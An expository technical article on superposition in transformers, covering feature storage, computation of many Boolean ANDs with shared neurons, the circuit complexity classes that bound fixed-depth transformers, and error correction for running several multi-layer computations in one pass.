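# Superposition and parallel computation in transformers, and how they relate to circuit complexity

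## Transformers, features and circuit classes

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed number of layers and outputs a prediction. That number limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass, but many more steps can run in parallel. Two fields have studied this parallel computation in different ways.

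Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, found that a network can store more quantities in a vector than the vector has coordinates, which they call superposition. Complexity theorists study which problems a transformer can solve as its input grows longer by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are idealised networks of logic gates. Both fields use the terms "circuit", "depth" and "parallelism", often with different meanings, and nobody has proved a general theorem that connects the two fields. Both are relevant to the practical question of how many parallel traces (separate chains of intermediate results) a model can carry forward in the same pass.

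### One forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation in full. For each of the n tokens in the input, the network adds two vectors of d numbers, one for the token itself and one for its position in the sequence. This gives one vector per position, and each layer changes the contents of these n vectors but not their number.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one. Position i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Several attention heads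 do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so information flows only from left to right.

The other part of the layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same weights to each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, adds a constant (the bias) to each entry, replaces negative entries with zero (ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries that ReLU acts on are the layer's neurons.

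Both parts add their output to the vector already at the position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, define the residual stream as this cumulative sum of all layer outputs at a token. A result from layer 3 stays available in layer 20 unless some layer in between cancels it. However, everything a position holds has to share the same d coordinates. Because their constructions apply one block of layers repeatedly, Merrill and Sabharwal have to reset used coordinates to zero so that leftovers from one round do not corrupt the next.

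The limit on dependent steps exists because each layer updates all positions at once, using only the previous layer's output. A step that needs the result of another must therefore come later in the stack. A model with L layers has 2L sublayers in sequence, and neither a longer input nor a wider vector increases that number. Text generation gets around the limit because each new token becomes input to another pass. Practitioners call the written-out intermediate steps a chain of thought.

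A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still solve some problems that seem to need many sequential steps, provided the input size is bounded. Suppose the input lists the edges of a graph, and the task is to find out whether a path leads from one node to another. Following the path edge by edge takes as many dependent steps as the path has edges. A network with room for all pairs of nodes can instead find which pairs lie within one edge of each other, then join those results to find the pairs within two edges, then four, then eight. Seven rounds cover every path in a graph of 128 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate from their constructions that 32 layers suffice for connectivity on graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. For regular languages, the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check, 32 layers suffice for strings of up to 107 symbols,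 and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. These results concern what suitable weights could do, and training may not find such weights. If the input can grow without bound, standard conjectures imply that no transformer with a fixed number of layers solves either problem.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the term as hard to define and offers three working definitions, but it commits to the view that networks represent features as directions in the space of activation vectors. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

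Feature i has a direction w_i and a strength x_i, and the vector at a position is the sum h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + .... The dot product of h with w_i gives a reading of feature i. If the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, this reading equals x_i exactly. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal directions. Feature superposition means storing more than d features by giving them nearly orthogonal directions and relying on few being active at once. This causes interference, meaning that the reading of one feature includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

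Five features in a plane are enough to show the mechanism. Their directions, A, B, C, D and E, point in order to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two corners apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. When several features are active, their overlaps with a given direction add.

| Active at strength 1 | A reads | B reads | C reads | D reads | E reads |
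|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With A alone, the two neighbours show a false 0.31 each, and the two far corners show negative numbers. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. A bias of −0.31 ahead of the ReLU removes the false positives as well, and only A remains. The bias also lowers A's own reading, from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network on this problem, with five equally important features that were each active on 5% of inputs, and the directions settled into a regular pentagon. The trained network had a slight negative bias too, along with weight vectors stretched to make up for what the bias takes away. (Gradient descent often got stuck on the way, so they fitted each model several times and kept the run with the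 lowest loss.)

Decoding can fail when two features are active together. A and B are both recovered correctly, since the same bias brings their readings back to exactly 1. A and C, which are 144 degrees apart, nearly cancel each other's readings, which fall to 0.19. B, which is inactive, reads 0.62, so only B remains after the bias and the ReLU. A better decoder would not necessarily help, because the sum of the directions A and C is 0.62 times the direction B. If features can take any strength, the stored vector is identical to one in which B alone is weakly active. When all five features are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input.

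No arrangement of the directions avoids this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general bound. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For five unit vectors in a plane the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly.

So the scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that most are inactive on most inputs. If each of the five is active independently on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 2.3% of inputs. At 50% they coincide on 81%, and the code is useless. Sparsity also affects how many features a network learns to store. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features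 became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in non-orthogonal directions. A version of the network without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity.

Features interfere with each other far less in high-dimensional spaces than in a plane. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) analyses random directions and estimates that the typical interference when reading one feature is on the order of √(k/d), where k features are active in a vector of width d. For 40 active features in a vector of 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.1. The required width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number stored, with which it grows only logarithmically.

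A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties (a polysemantic neuron) can be a sign of superposition but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two orthogonal feature directions in a plane are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the features overlap and that a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy.

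### Three claims under one name

The pentagon example concerns only storage. The network takes in five numbers and is meant to return the same five. Computing with features requires producing new ones, and the example does not show that a network can do that.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representing features in superposition from computing in superposition. Its basic task is the logical AND of every pair of features. A single neuron can compute one such AND exactly, because ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) equals 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, 100 features need 4,950 neurons. Computation in superposition uses fewer neurons than functions. Each neuron contributes to many ANDs, each AND is an average over many neurons, and both inputs and outputs are in compressed form. Researchers have proved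 bounds on how few neurons are enough, and for broad families of tasks, computing needs much more width than storing.

Papers do not quite agree on what "computing in superposition" means. Li and colleagues say that a network does this when it makes many decisions from one vector that holds more features than dimensions. In their model every gate has its own output unit, so the gates share the stored vector but not neurons. A bound on width in that setting differs from a bound on the number of neurons, and the two are easy to confuse when papers use the same phrase for both.

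The third claim comes from work on reasoning without words. A model can skip choosing a token and feed its last hidden vector straight back as the next input, a method called continuous thought. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this method on directed graph reachability, where the model is given the edges of a graph, a root node and two candidate nodes, and must find which candidate the root can reach. In their construction, a continuous thought is a sum of the vectors of several nodes on the frontier of the search. Zhu and colleagues call this a superposition state, after quantum mechanics, but the name "summed search state" avoids confusion with superposition of features. Reading a node out of this sum causes no interference, because they assume that the token vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each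 other.

Feature superposition allows far more features than dimensions as long as few are active, whereas an orthonormal summed state allows no more candidates than dimensions but lets any number be active together. For example, a vector of 1,000 coordinates can hold the sum of 1,000 orthonormal candidates, and each can still be recovered exactly. In a code like the pentagon, activating all the features at once would make them unrecoverable. A trained model could combine the two schemes by using candidate vectors that overlap, but they would interfere with each other, and one would have to check whether the sum is still readable.

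None of these claims establishes a parallel trace. To run a chain of intermediate results through several layers, a model must store a result at every layer and compute the next layer's result from it. To run two chains in the same vectors, it must do this for both without either corrupting the other. Evidence that a layer stores thousands of features doesn't show whether the model ever runs two chains at once.

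### Two meanings of "circuit"

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as a group of neurons that together compute the absolute value of one input. Researchers find these mechanistic circuits by inspection and experiment, and they can be wrong about where a circuit ends.

A Boolean circuit is a mathematical object made of gates joined by wires that never form a loop. Starting from the input bits, each gate applies a fixed logical function to the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. Circuits are not trained, and their properties are established by definition and proof.

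Papers connect networks and Boolean circuits in both directions, which adds to the confusion. Hänni and colleagues start from a Boolean circuit and build a network that imitates it, with the circuit's bits as features in superposition. Proofs about the power of transformers start from a transformer instead. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual argument, which replaces each operation in each layer with a small arrangement of gates, down to the arithmetic on individual bits. If the number of layers is fixed, the resulting Boolean circuit has a fixed depth. A single model might therefore contain thousands of mechanistic circuits and still correspond, for each input length, to one Boolean circuit.

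### Size, depth and uniformity

The size of a Boolean circuit is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to time on a machine where all gates at the same level fire together. A gate's fan-in is the number of wires that enter it. Some circuit classes cap fan-in at two, while others leave it unbounded.

A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists study how the circuits' size and depth grow with n, and nearly always require the size to stay below some polynomial in n. Without that cap, constant depth would be enough for any problem, because a circuit of exponential size can encode a table of all possible inputs and answers.

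If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, a circuit family can solve a problem that no computer program can decide. For each n, a tiny circuit can output a hardwired answer to the nth instance of the problem. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a computation with limited resources can construct the circuit for length n given only n. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses two versions. FO-uniformity, equivalent to DLOGTIME-uniformity, is stricter and requires a construction simple enough to express in first-order logic. L-uniformity allows any construction by a machine whose working memory grows only logarithmically with n. Uniformity matters for transformers because the same trained weights must handle inputs of every length.

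The classes below differ mainly in depth and in the gates they permit. All the circuit classes assume polynomial size.

| Class | Definition | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, unlimited fan-in | The AND of every pair of input bits |
| TC0 | As AC0, with majority gates added | Whether more than half of the input bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; fan-in at most two | The value of a Boolean formula written out in the input |
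| NL | A nondeterministic machine with memory proportional to log n | Whether a directed path leads from one node to another |
| TC^d | The gates of TC0, with depth proportional to (log n)^d | The value of a circuit of this very type, given as input |
| NC | Depth at most some power of log n | The product of a long list of matrices |
| P | An ordinary machine in polynomial time | The value of any Boolean circuit, given as input |

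NL and P are defined in terms of machines rather than circuits. A nondeterministic machine may guess at each step, and it accepts if some sequence of guesses succeeds. It can solve graph reachability with little memory by guessing a path one node at a time and storing only the current node and the number of steps taken. The circuit-evaluation problems given for TC^d and P differ in circuit depth, which is proportional to (log n)^d for TC^d but can be as large as the number of gates for P. No known method reduces the depth of every circuit in the P problem to a power of log n.

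Several of the examples are also complete for their classes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be turned into it by a simple translation, called a reduction. Directed reachability is complete for NL, so if constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, they could solve everything in NL, and the two classes would be the same. Merrill and Sabharwal rely heavily on completeness to let one problem represent a whole class.

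AC0 lies inside TC0, which lies inside NC1, then NL, then TC^1, TC^2 and so on. NC is the union of the TC^d classes, and it lies inside P. Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, since no AC0 circuit family computes majority, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. Any later inclusion could be an equality, and nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P, although hardly any complexity theorist expects it.

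Under common assumptions about numeric precision, a transformer of fixed depth can provably solve only problems in TC0. The claims that it cannot evaluate Boolean formulas or decide reachability depend on the unproven assumptions that TC0 differs from NC1 and from NL, respectively. The belief that some problems in P cannot be solved efficiently in parallel likewise depends on the conjecture that NC and P differ.

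## Computing many functions with shared neurons in one layer

A layer that uses one neuron per pair to compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean features needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. If at most k features are on for any one input, and k is small, almost all of these neurons are inactive. For example, five active features make only ten ANDs true. Hänni and colleagues worked out how far a layer can reduce the number of neurons by sharing them among pairs. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on what sharing can achieve in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

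Every Boolean function of two inputs is a weighted sum of a constant, the inputs and their AND. For example, XOR, which is true when exactly one of x_1 and x_2 is true, equals x_1 + x_2 minus twice their AND. A later layer with access to the features and all their ANDs can therefore compute every other two-input function as a weighted sum.

The outputs have no neurons of their own, so Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is within a small error ε of the right answer on every permitted input. The error has to be small because a weighted sum of the raw inputs already gets fairly close. The formula (x_1 + x_2)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4 when neither feature is on, 1/4 when one is, and 3/4 when both are, so it is always off by exactly 1/4. No linear formula has a smaller maximum error. Any linear formula's values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the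 same sum as its values at (0,1) and (1,0), but the right answers sum to 1 and 0, so the four errors total at least 1 and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

An error of 1/4 is too large for further calculation. Suppose a later layer must compute the sum of "1 AND 2" and "3 AND 4". Adding the two linear formulas gives (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 − 1)/2, which is also the result for "1 AND 3" and "2 AND 4". Only a nonlinear step can supply the missing information about which inputs are paired.

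### Random subsets of features

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input. Each feature is in the subset with probability p and has weight 1, and the neuron has a bias of −1. If c features in the subset are on, the neuron outputs ReLU(c − 1), which is 0 when at most one of them is on, 1 when two are on, and 2 when three are on.

To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both. If i and j are on and all other features are off, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1.

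The error comes from other active features in the same subsets. Suppose i is on and j is off. Feature i alone cancels the bias, so every further active feature in a subset adds 1 to that neuron's output. Each other feature belongs to about a fraction p of the subsets that contain both i and j, so the k − 1 other active features raise the average from 0 to about (k − 1)p. If i and j are both on, the k − 2 other active features raise the average from 1 to about 1 + (k − 2)p. If both are off, a false output requires two other active features in one subset, so the error is smaller, on the order of k²p².

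Sparsity controls the error because inactive features add nothing to it, however many subsets contain them. The error therefore depends on k and p, not on m.

Making p smaller reduces the error, but each pair needs enough neurons that read both of its members. Of n neurons, about np² read both members of a given pair. Hänni and colleagues set this number to a power of log m, which is large enough to ensure that every pair has enough neurons despite random variation. This makes p about 1/√n, up to log factors, and the error about k/√n. For a fixed number of active features, Shi and colleagues give the resulting width as order log⁸ m/ε².

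As a rough example, with 10,000 features, a million neurons and p = 0.01, each neuron reads about 100 features, and each of the 50 million pairs of features shares about 100 neurons. When five features are on, the readout for a pair with only one active feature is typically about 0.04 instead of 0. Doubling the number of features would quadruple the number of pairs but require hardly any more neurons.

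The proved bound is much weaker at such sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. An error of 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100, which puts it above the one-neuron-per-pair count. The theorem describes growth for very large m and can't be used to estimate how wide a practical layer must be.

### Eight features by hand

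Eight features have 28 pairs. Fourteen neurons are enough to compute all the ANDs if each neuron reads four features, chosen as follows:

1234, 5678, 1256, 3478, 1278, 3456, 1357, 2468, 1368, 2457, 1458, 2367, 1467, 2358.

These subsets follow a regular pattern rather than being random, which keeps the arithmetic exact. Any two features share three neurons, and any three share one.

Suppose features 1 and 2 are on. Neurons 1234, 1256 and 1278 contain both features and output 1. The other eleven neurons contain at most one active feature and output 0. The reading for "1 AND 2" is the average of the three neurons that contain both 1 and 2, which is 1. The reading for "1 AND 4" is the average of neurons 1234, 1458 and 1467, which output 1, 0 and 0, so it is 1/3 when it should be 0. A cut-off at 1/2 still gives the right answer for all 28 pairs.

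| Features on | 1 AND 2 reads | 1 AND 4 reads | 7 AND 8 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

With three features on, the readout for "1 AND 4" is 2/3, so the cut-off has to move up to between 2/3 and 1. With four on, the readout is 1, the same as for a true pair when nothing else is active, so no fixed cut-off can separate the two cases.

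In this layout, the readout for a pair with one active member is always (k − 1)/3. This is the random construction's (k − 1)p with p replaced by 1/3, because a third of the neurons that read a given pair also read any given third feature. The corresponding fraction in the million-neuron layer above is 1/100, so that layer tolerates many more active features.

### When the inputs already overlap

In the example, each input feature has its own coordinate. In a transformer, the MLP's input features may themselves be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues therefore give each neuron a weight vector equal to the sum of the directions of the features in its subset. The neuron then receives the count c plus interference, because each active feature overlaps slightly with the other features' directions in the sum.

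Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the overlap can be positive or negative. A subset holds about pm features, so for a fixed number of active features the interference is a sum of about pm random terms of this size, which is typically about √(pm/d). This sum has to stay well below 1, or neurons will fire when they should not. The total number of features now matters because even an inactive feature contributes its direction to the weights.

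With p at about 1/√n, the condition becomes m < d√n. If the layer has as many neurons as its input has dimensions, this is m < n^(3/2), or n > m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give the same figure of m^(2/3), up to log factors, for all pairs of m superposed features. For a million features, this is 10,000 neurons before log factors, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ if each pair had its own neuron.

The estimate depends on positive and negative interference cancelling. If all the terms had the same sign, they would add up to pm/√d and the limit would drop to m < n, removing the benefit of superposition. With random directions, such alignment is rare enough for a proof to cover every sufficiently sparse input, but there is no such guarantee for a trained network. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so features computed by one layer tend to overlap positively when they reach the next. This is one reason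 computing over several layers needs error correction.

The exponent 2/3 can be lowered for this task. Shi and colleagues list a width of about √m/ε², again up to log factors, for a single layer with a suitably designed input code. They also describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that a layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable.

The readout in that case uses only the signs of the weights. For a given pair of features, it splits the neurons into those that both features push in the same direction and those that they push in opposite directions. When both features are on, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. ReLU keeps only positive values, so the first group, whose inputs vary more, has a higher average output. When at most one feature is on, both groups have the same average, apart from random error. The difference between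 the group averages, suitably scaled, therefore gives the AND with an error of about 1/√n. Interference on an individual neuron does not have to be small, because the readout averages over the whole layer.

This result weakens the evidence from linear probes, which are weighted sums that researchers often fit to a network's activations to test whether the network represents some property. A successful probe for an AND may have found something that a random layer would also contain. As Shi and colleagues argue, only evidence about what the later layers do can show that the network uses the AND.

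### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit consider a more demanding task, in which one architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. Each instance of the task specifies m' pairs and the order in which their ANDs appear in the output. Only the architecture's parameters change between instances.

Two different instances need different parameters, because with the same parameters the network would produce the same outputs for both and be wrong on one. A fixed set of m' pairs can appear in m'! orders, and each order is a separate instance. A network with B bits of parameters has 2^B possible settings, so B must be at least log₂(m'!), which is on the order of m' log m'.

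With a constant number of bits per parameter, the network needs on the order of m' log m' parameters. A network with a fixed number of layers and n × n weight matrices has on the order of n² parameters, so n must be at least on the order of √(m' log m'). For a million outputs, log₂(m'!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix for about 1,500 neurons.

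The parameter bound applies to any device controlled by a string of bits, since its proof does not rely on ReLU, layers or training. It also holds when the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction δ of inputs. Two instances that differ on very few inputs could then share parameters, so Adler and Shavit select a large set of instances in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2δ of the test inputs. The network's behaviour is then closer to the intended instance than to any other in the set, as in an error-correcting code. This set is still large enough to give a bound with the same order of growth.

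When m' is much smaller than the number of possible pairs, most inputs with two active features make none of the chosen ANDs true, so a network that always outputs zeros would be right almost every time. The proof for this version avoids this problem by using one test input for each chosen pair, in which only that pair is active.

Much of the bound comes from fixing the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, the number of instances is the number of ways to choose m' pairs out of m(m − 1)/2. For a network that makes no errors, the requirement falls to about m' log(m(m − 1)/(2m')) bits. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharper bound may overstate the requirement for tasks in which order does not matter. In a real network, a later layer might be able to read the outputs wherever they are.

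### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also show that about √m' · log m' neurons are enough to give exact answers for any instance with at most two active inputs, where the inputs and outputs are both compressed. This is only a factor of √(log m') above their lower bound.

Each feature's code is a random set of about log m' of the n coordinates, and the input vector is the sum of the active features' codes. Averaging the input vector over a feature's coordinates approximately recovers that feature's value. Each output AND has a small random set of neurons, called its output channel. The weights send both inputs of the AND to its channel, where a bias of −1 leaves a positive value only if both are on. The next matrix averages over each channel and writes the result in a new code. Further ReLU steps then round the values to exactly 0 or 1. The network never computes the full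 lists of m inputs or m' outputs, because consecutive matrices are multiplied together into n × n matrices before it runs.

The channel method assigns neurons to outputs, whereas Hänni and colleagues assign them to inputs. Neither method suits every instance. With channels, an input that appears in u of the ANDs connects to about u log m' neurons, and two such inputs share roughly (u log m')²/n neurons by chance. When u reaches m'^(1/4), this overlap is about as large as a channel, and for larger u the noise it causes exceeds the signal.

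For inputs that appear in more than m'^(1/4) of the m' ANDs, Adler and Shavit switch to assigning each input a random subset of neurons, and read each AND from the neurons that its two inputs' subsets share. There is room for this because the ANDs have only 2m' input slots in total, so at most 2m'^(3/4) inputs can be used this often. Pairs that combine a frequently used input with a less used one need separate treatment, including a gate that detects when two frequently used inputs are on together.

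Relaxing the restriction from two active inputs to v multiplies the width by a factor on the order of v · 2^v · log m, and v · 2^v is 10,240 when v = 10. The bounds therefore nearly match only for extremely sparse inputs. Some form of sparsity is probably unavoidable, however. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that a single layer computing these ANDs for arbitrary inputs, with even a modest reduction in neurons, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture holds that no method for finding two vectors with no 1 in common in a long list of Boolean vectors is much faster than comparing all pairs.

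### Why the results are compatible

For all pairs of m = 1,000 features, the formula m^(2/3) gives 100 neurons. The pairs produce m' = 499,500 outputs, for which the lower-bound formula √(m' log m') gives about 3,000 neurons. Neither figure includes constants, and the first also omits log factors, but these omissions cannot explain the difference, because the lower bound grows slightly faster than m, so its ratio to m^(2/3) keeps increasing.

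The results are compatible because the lower bound depends on how many different functions a network must be able to compute. "All pairs, in a fixed order" is one function, and selecting from a list of one takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the unordered bound, setting m' = m(m − 1)/2 likewise makes the logarithm zero. Adler and Shavit stress that their theorem does not limit any particular function. A designer can use a short rule, such as "connect each neuron at random", to build one function into the architecture or the weights.

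Shi and colleagues identify the same difference when they compare the published widths. They also reject the explanation that the gap arises because Hänni and colleagues allow approximate readings while Adler and Shavit require exact answers. Any reading with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a cut-off at 1/2, so exactness alone cannot account for the gap.

An early version of the all-pairs construction needed even fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit attribute this to the fact that only its neurons were in superposition, while each input and each output had its own coordinate. This difference matters for the bound on neurons but not for the bound on parameters, which holds regardless of how a network stores inputs and outputs.

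The same all-pairs layer works for any ordered list of m' ANDs if the corresponding readout vectors are chosen in the right order. These vectors form a readout matrix with m' rows of n entries each. The choice of rows specifies the list, so a large readout can hold the information that the layer lacks. The parameter bound still holds once those entries count as parameters, but the bound on neurons no longer follows, because its last step assumes that every matrix is n × n.

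The methods of Hänni and colleagues need more neurons if a network must compute freely chosen functions and keep the outputs compressed. Adler and Shavit put the width these methods then need at about m'^(2/3), where m' is the number of outputs. This is above Adler and Shavit's own lower bound. The exponent 2/3 also appears in the result for all pairs, but there the width is m^(2/3), where m is the number of input features. In terms of outputs, that width is only about m'^(1/3).

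| Result | What the network computes | One function or many | Neurons, up to log factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | All pairs of m features | One | 1/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, superposed inputs | All pairs of m features | One | m^(2/3), or √m/ε² with a designed input code |
| Hänni and colleagues, several layers | Any sparse circuit of width m' | Many | m'^(2/3) |
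| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Any ordered list of m' pairs | Many | At least √m' |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of m' pairs | Many | √m' |

The rows assume a fixed limit on the number of active features, and the lower bound also assumes fixed depth and numeric precision.

### Storing features and computing with them

The number of features a vector can store grows exponentially with its width, as long as only a few are active at once. A standard estimate for random vectors shows that 4,096 dimensions have room for more than 10¹⁷ directions with no pairwise overlap above 0.2. When two features are active, projecting the vector onto a feature's direction gives at least 0.8 if that feature is active and at most 0.4 if it is not, so a cut-off can tell the two cases apart.

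The limit for computation is much lower. Adler and Shavit's lower bound implies that a network of width n can compute at most on the order of n²/log n freely chosen outputs, or about 1.4 million for n = 4,096, ignoring a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues give a similar figure of roughly n² computable features, but Shi and colleagues caution that this is an informal estimate, not a theorem.

Storage is also limited once more features are active. Shi and colleagues report a theorem about reading all features with one fixed linear map, to a set accuracy and for every combination of k active features. The width this requires grows nearly as k², but only logarithmically with the total number of features. A decoder that solves for the active features separately on each input can work with a width close to k. Neurons apply fixed weights to their input, so a layer that computes with stored features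 is closer to the linear case.

The gap between storage and computation depends on the freedom to choose which functions the layer computes. A random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable without anyone choosing those functions. The number of features can be any fixed power of n, so the ANDs can far outnumber n². The quadratic limit applies when the layer must produce particular outputs in particular places, and its parameters have to specify them.

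Whether it applies to a trained language model depends on how arbitrary the functions in that model are. Adler and Shavit sketch a possible test in which the same architecture is trained on many shuffled versions of a text. If different shuffles always produced clearly different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters for a text of r words. They do not attempt to prove that this happens.

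## Running several multi-layer computations in one pass

A layer of shared neurons gives approximate answers, and the next layer in a deep network has to compute with them. In the eight-feature layout above, the readings for 15 pairs are 1/3 when they should be 0 if only features 1 and 2 are on. A cut-off removes these errors if it is applied to each pair's reading separately, but a second layer that also shares its neurons adds many readings before applying its ReLU. If one of its neurons sums six of the false readings and has a bias of −1, it outputs 1, the same output it would give if exactly two of its inputs were true.

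A parallel trace has to pass through many such layers, so the number of traces a network can carry depends on how quickly errors build up and what resources it takes to remove them.

### Rounding between layers

Hänni and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially with depth if their AND layers directly follow one another, so they put an error-correction layer after each one. This works because a Boolean feature is always 0 or 1, so any value in between must be noise.

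A layer with more features than neurons cannot round each feature separately, so it rounds its own coordinates. Suppose the layer has d coordinates and only a few features are active at once.

1. Each of the m features gets a random set of about √d coordinates, with a random sign for each.
2. The layer reads every feature from the incoming vector and adds the reading, with its sign, to each coordinate in that feature's set.
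3. Each coordinate moves to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. The next layer reads a feature by undoing the signs and averaging over its set.

Without noise, a coordinate would hold 0 if no active feature uses it and 1 or −1 if one does. Rounding restores that number as long as the noise is below 1/3. One step of the rounding function is 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 up to x = 1/3 and 1 from x = 2/3 on. The full function has four such steps, so each coordinate needs eight ReLUs.

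The limit on m comes from the noise in step 2. Each coordinate collects readings of about m/√d features, nearly all of them inactive, and each reading is off by about 1/√d. The errors have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their total is about √m/d^0.75. That total stays small only if m is below roughly d^1.5.

For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is 262,144. With that many features, each coordinate would collect 4,096 readings, each with an error of about 1/64. These errors add up to about 1, but rounding can only remove a total error of up to 1/3. With 16,384 features, the total error is typically 1/4, but it would still exceed 1/3 in nearly one coordinate in five. The theorem's log factors, which these figures leave out, make the errors small enough for rounding to remove.

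A network of width d that alternates AND layers with correction layers can emulate a sparse Boolean circuit with about d^1.5 gates per level and any polynomial depth. A circuit with m gates per level needs a network of width about m^(2/3)·s², up to log factors, where s is the largest number of bits that are 1 at any level. The network may fail on a fraction of these sparse inputs that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m. With a million gates per level, s = 10 raises the required width from about 10,000 neurons to about a million, which is no better than one neuron per gate.

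The correction layers also double the depth. A circuit with L levels takes 2L layers, so 32 MLP layers can emulate 16 levels, whereas a network with one neuron per gate could compute a level in every layer. The construction doesn't shorten the emulated circuit either, since a gate at level 10 still needs the results of level 9. Hänni and colleagues describe a way to flatten a shallow circuit into one layer, but the width of that layer grows exponentially with L. Each output of an L-level circuit depends on at most 2^L inputs, so it is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs, and a single layer can compute all of those ANDs together.

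Adler and Shavit's construction rounds to exact values, so errors do not build up and it can run any number of steps in sequence, each taking a constant number of layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts its capacity of nearly d² with the d^1.5 that Hänni and colleagues reach with approximate linear readouts.

### From logic gates to whole networks

A more general construction than one for logic gates stores T complete small MLPs in one large MLP. Each small MLP has L layers of d neurons (d now means the width of a small network), and the large one has L layers of D neurons. On any one input, at most z of the small MLPs are active, and the others receive zeros. The construction is meant for cases where Td is larger than D, since otherwise every small MLP can have its own neurons.

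The embedding divides each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The i-th neuron of every small network goes into the i-th block, where S of the large network's neurons act as copies of it. Averaging over the copies recovers its value. Any two small networks share at most one of the large network's neurons per block, so in each block an active network can corrupt at most one of another network's S copies.

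The large weight matrix is a sum of T terms. Each term reads one small network's values from the previous layer, applies that network's weights and writes the results to its neurons in the next layer. The allocation of neurons to networks changes at random between layers so that the same networks don't keep sharing neurons.

Errors arise in two stages. Suppose network A is active, network B is inactive, and they share a neuron. B's average should be 0, but it includes A's value divided by S. In the next layer, B's weights act on this false value and write the result to B's neurons, some of which also belong to active networks. Each contribution is small, but nearly T inactive networks can contribute, so the noise that reaches an active network grows with the number of networks stored as well as the number running.

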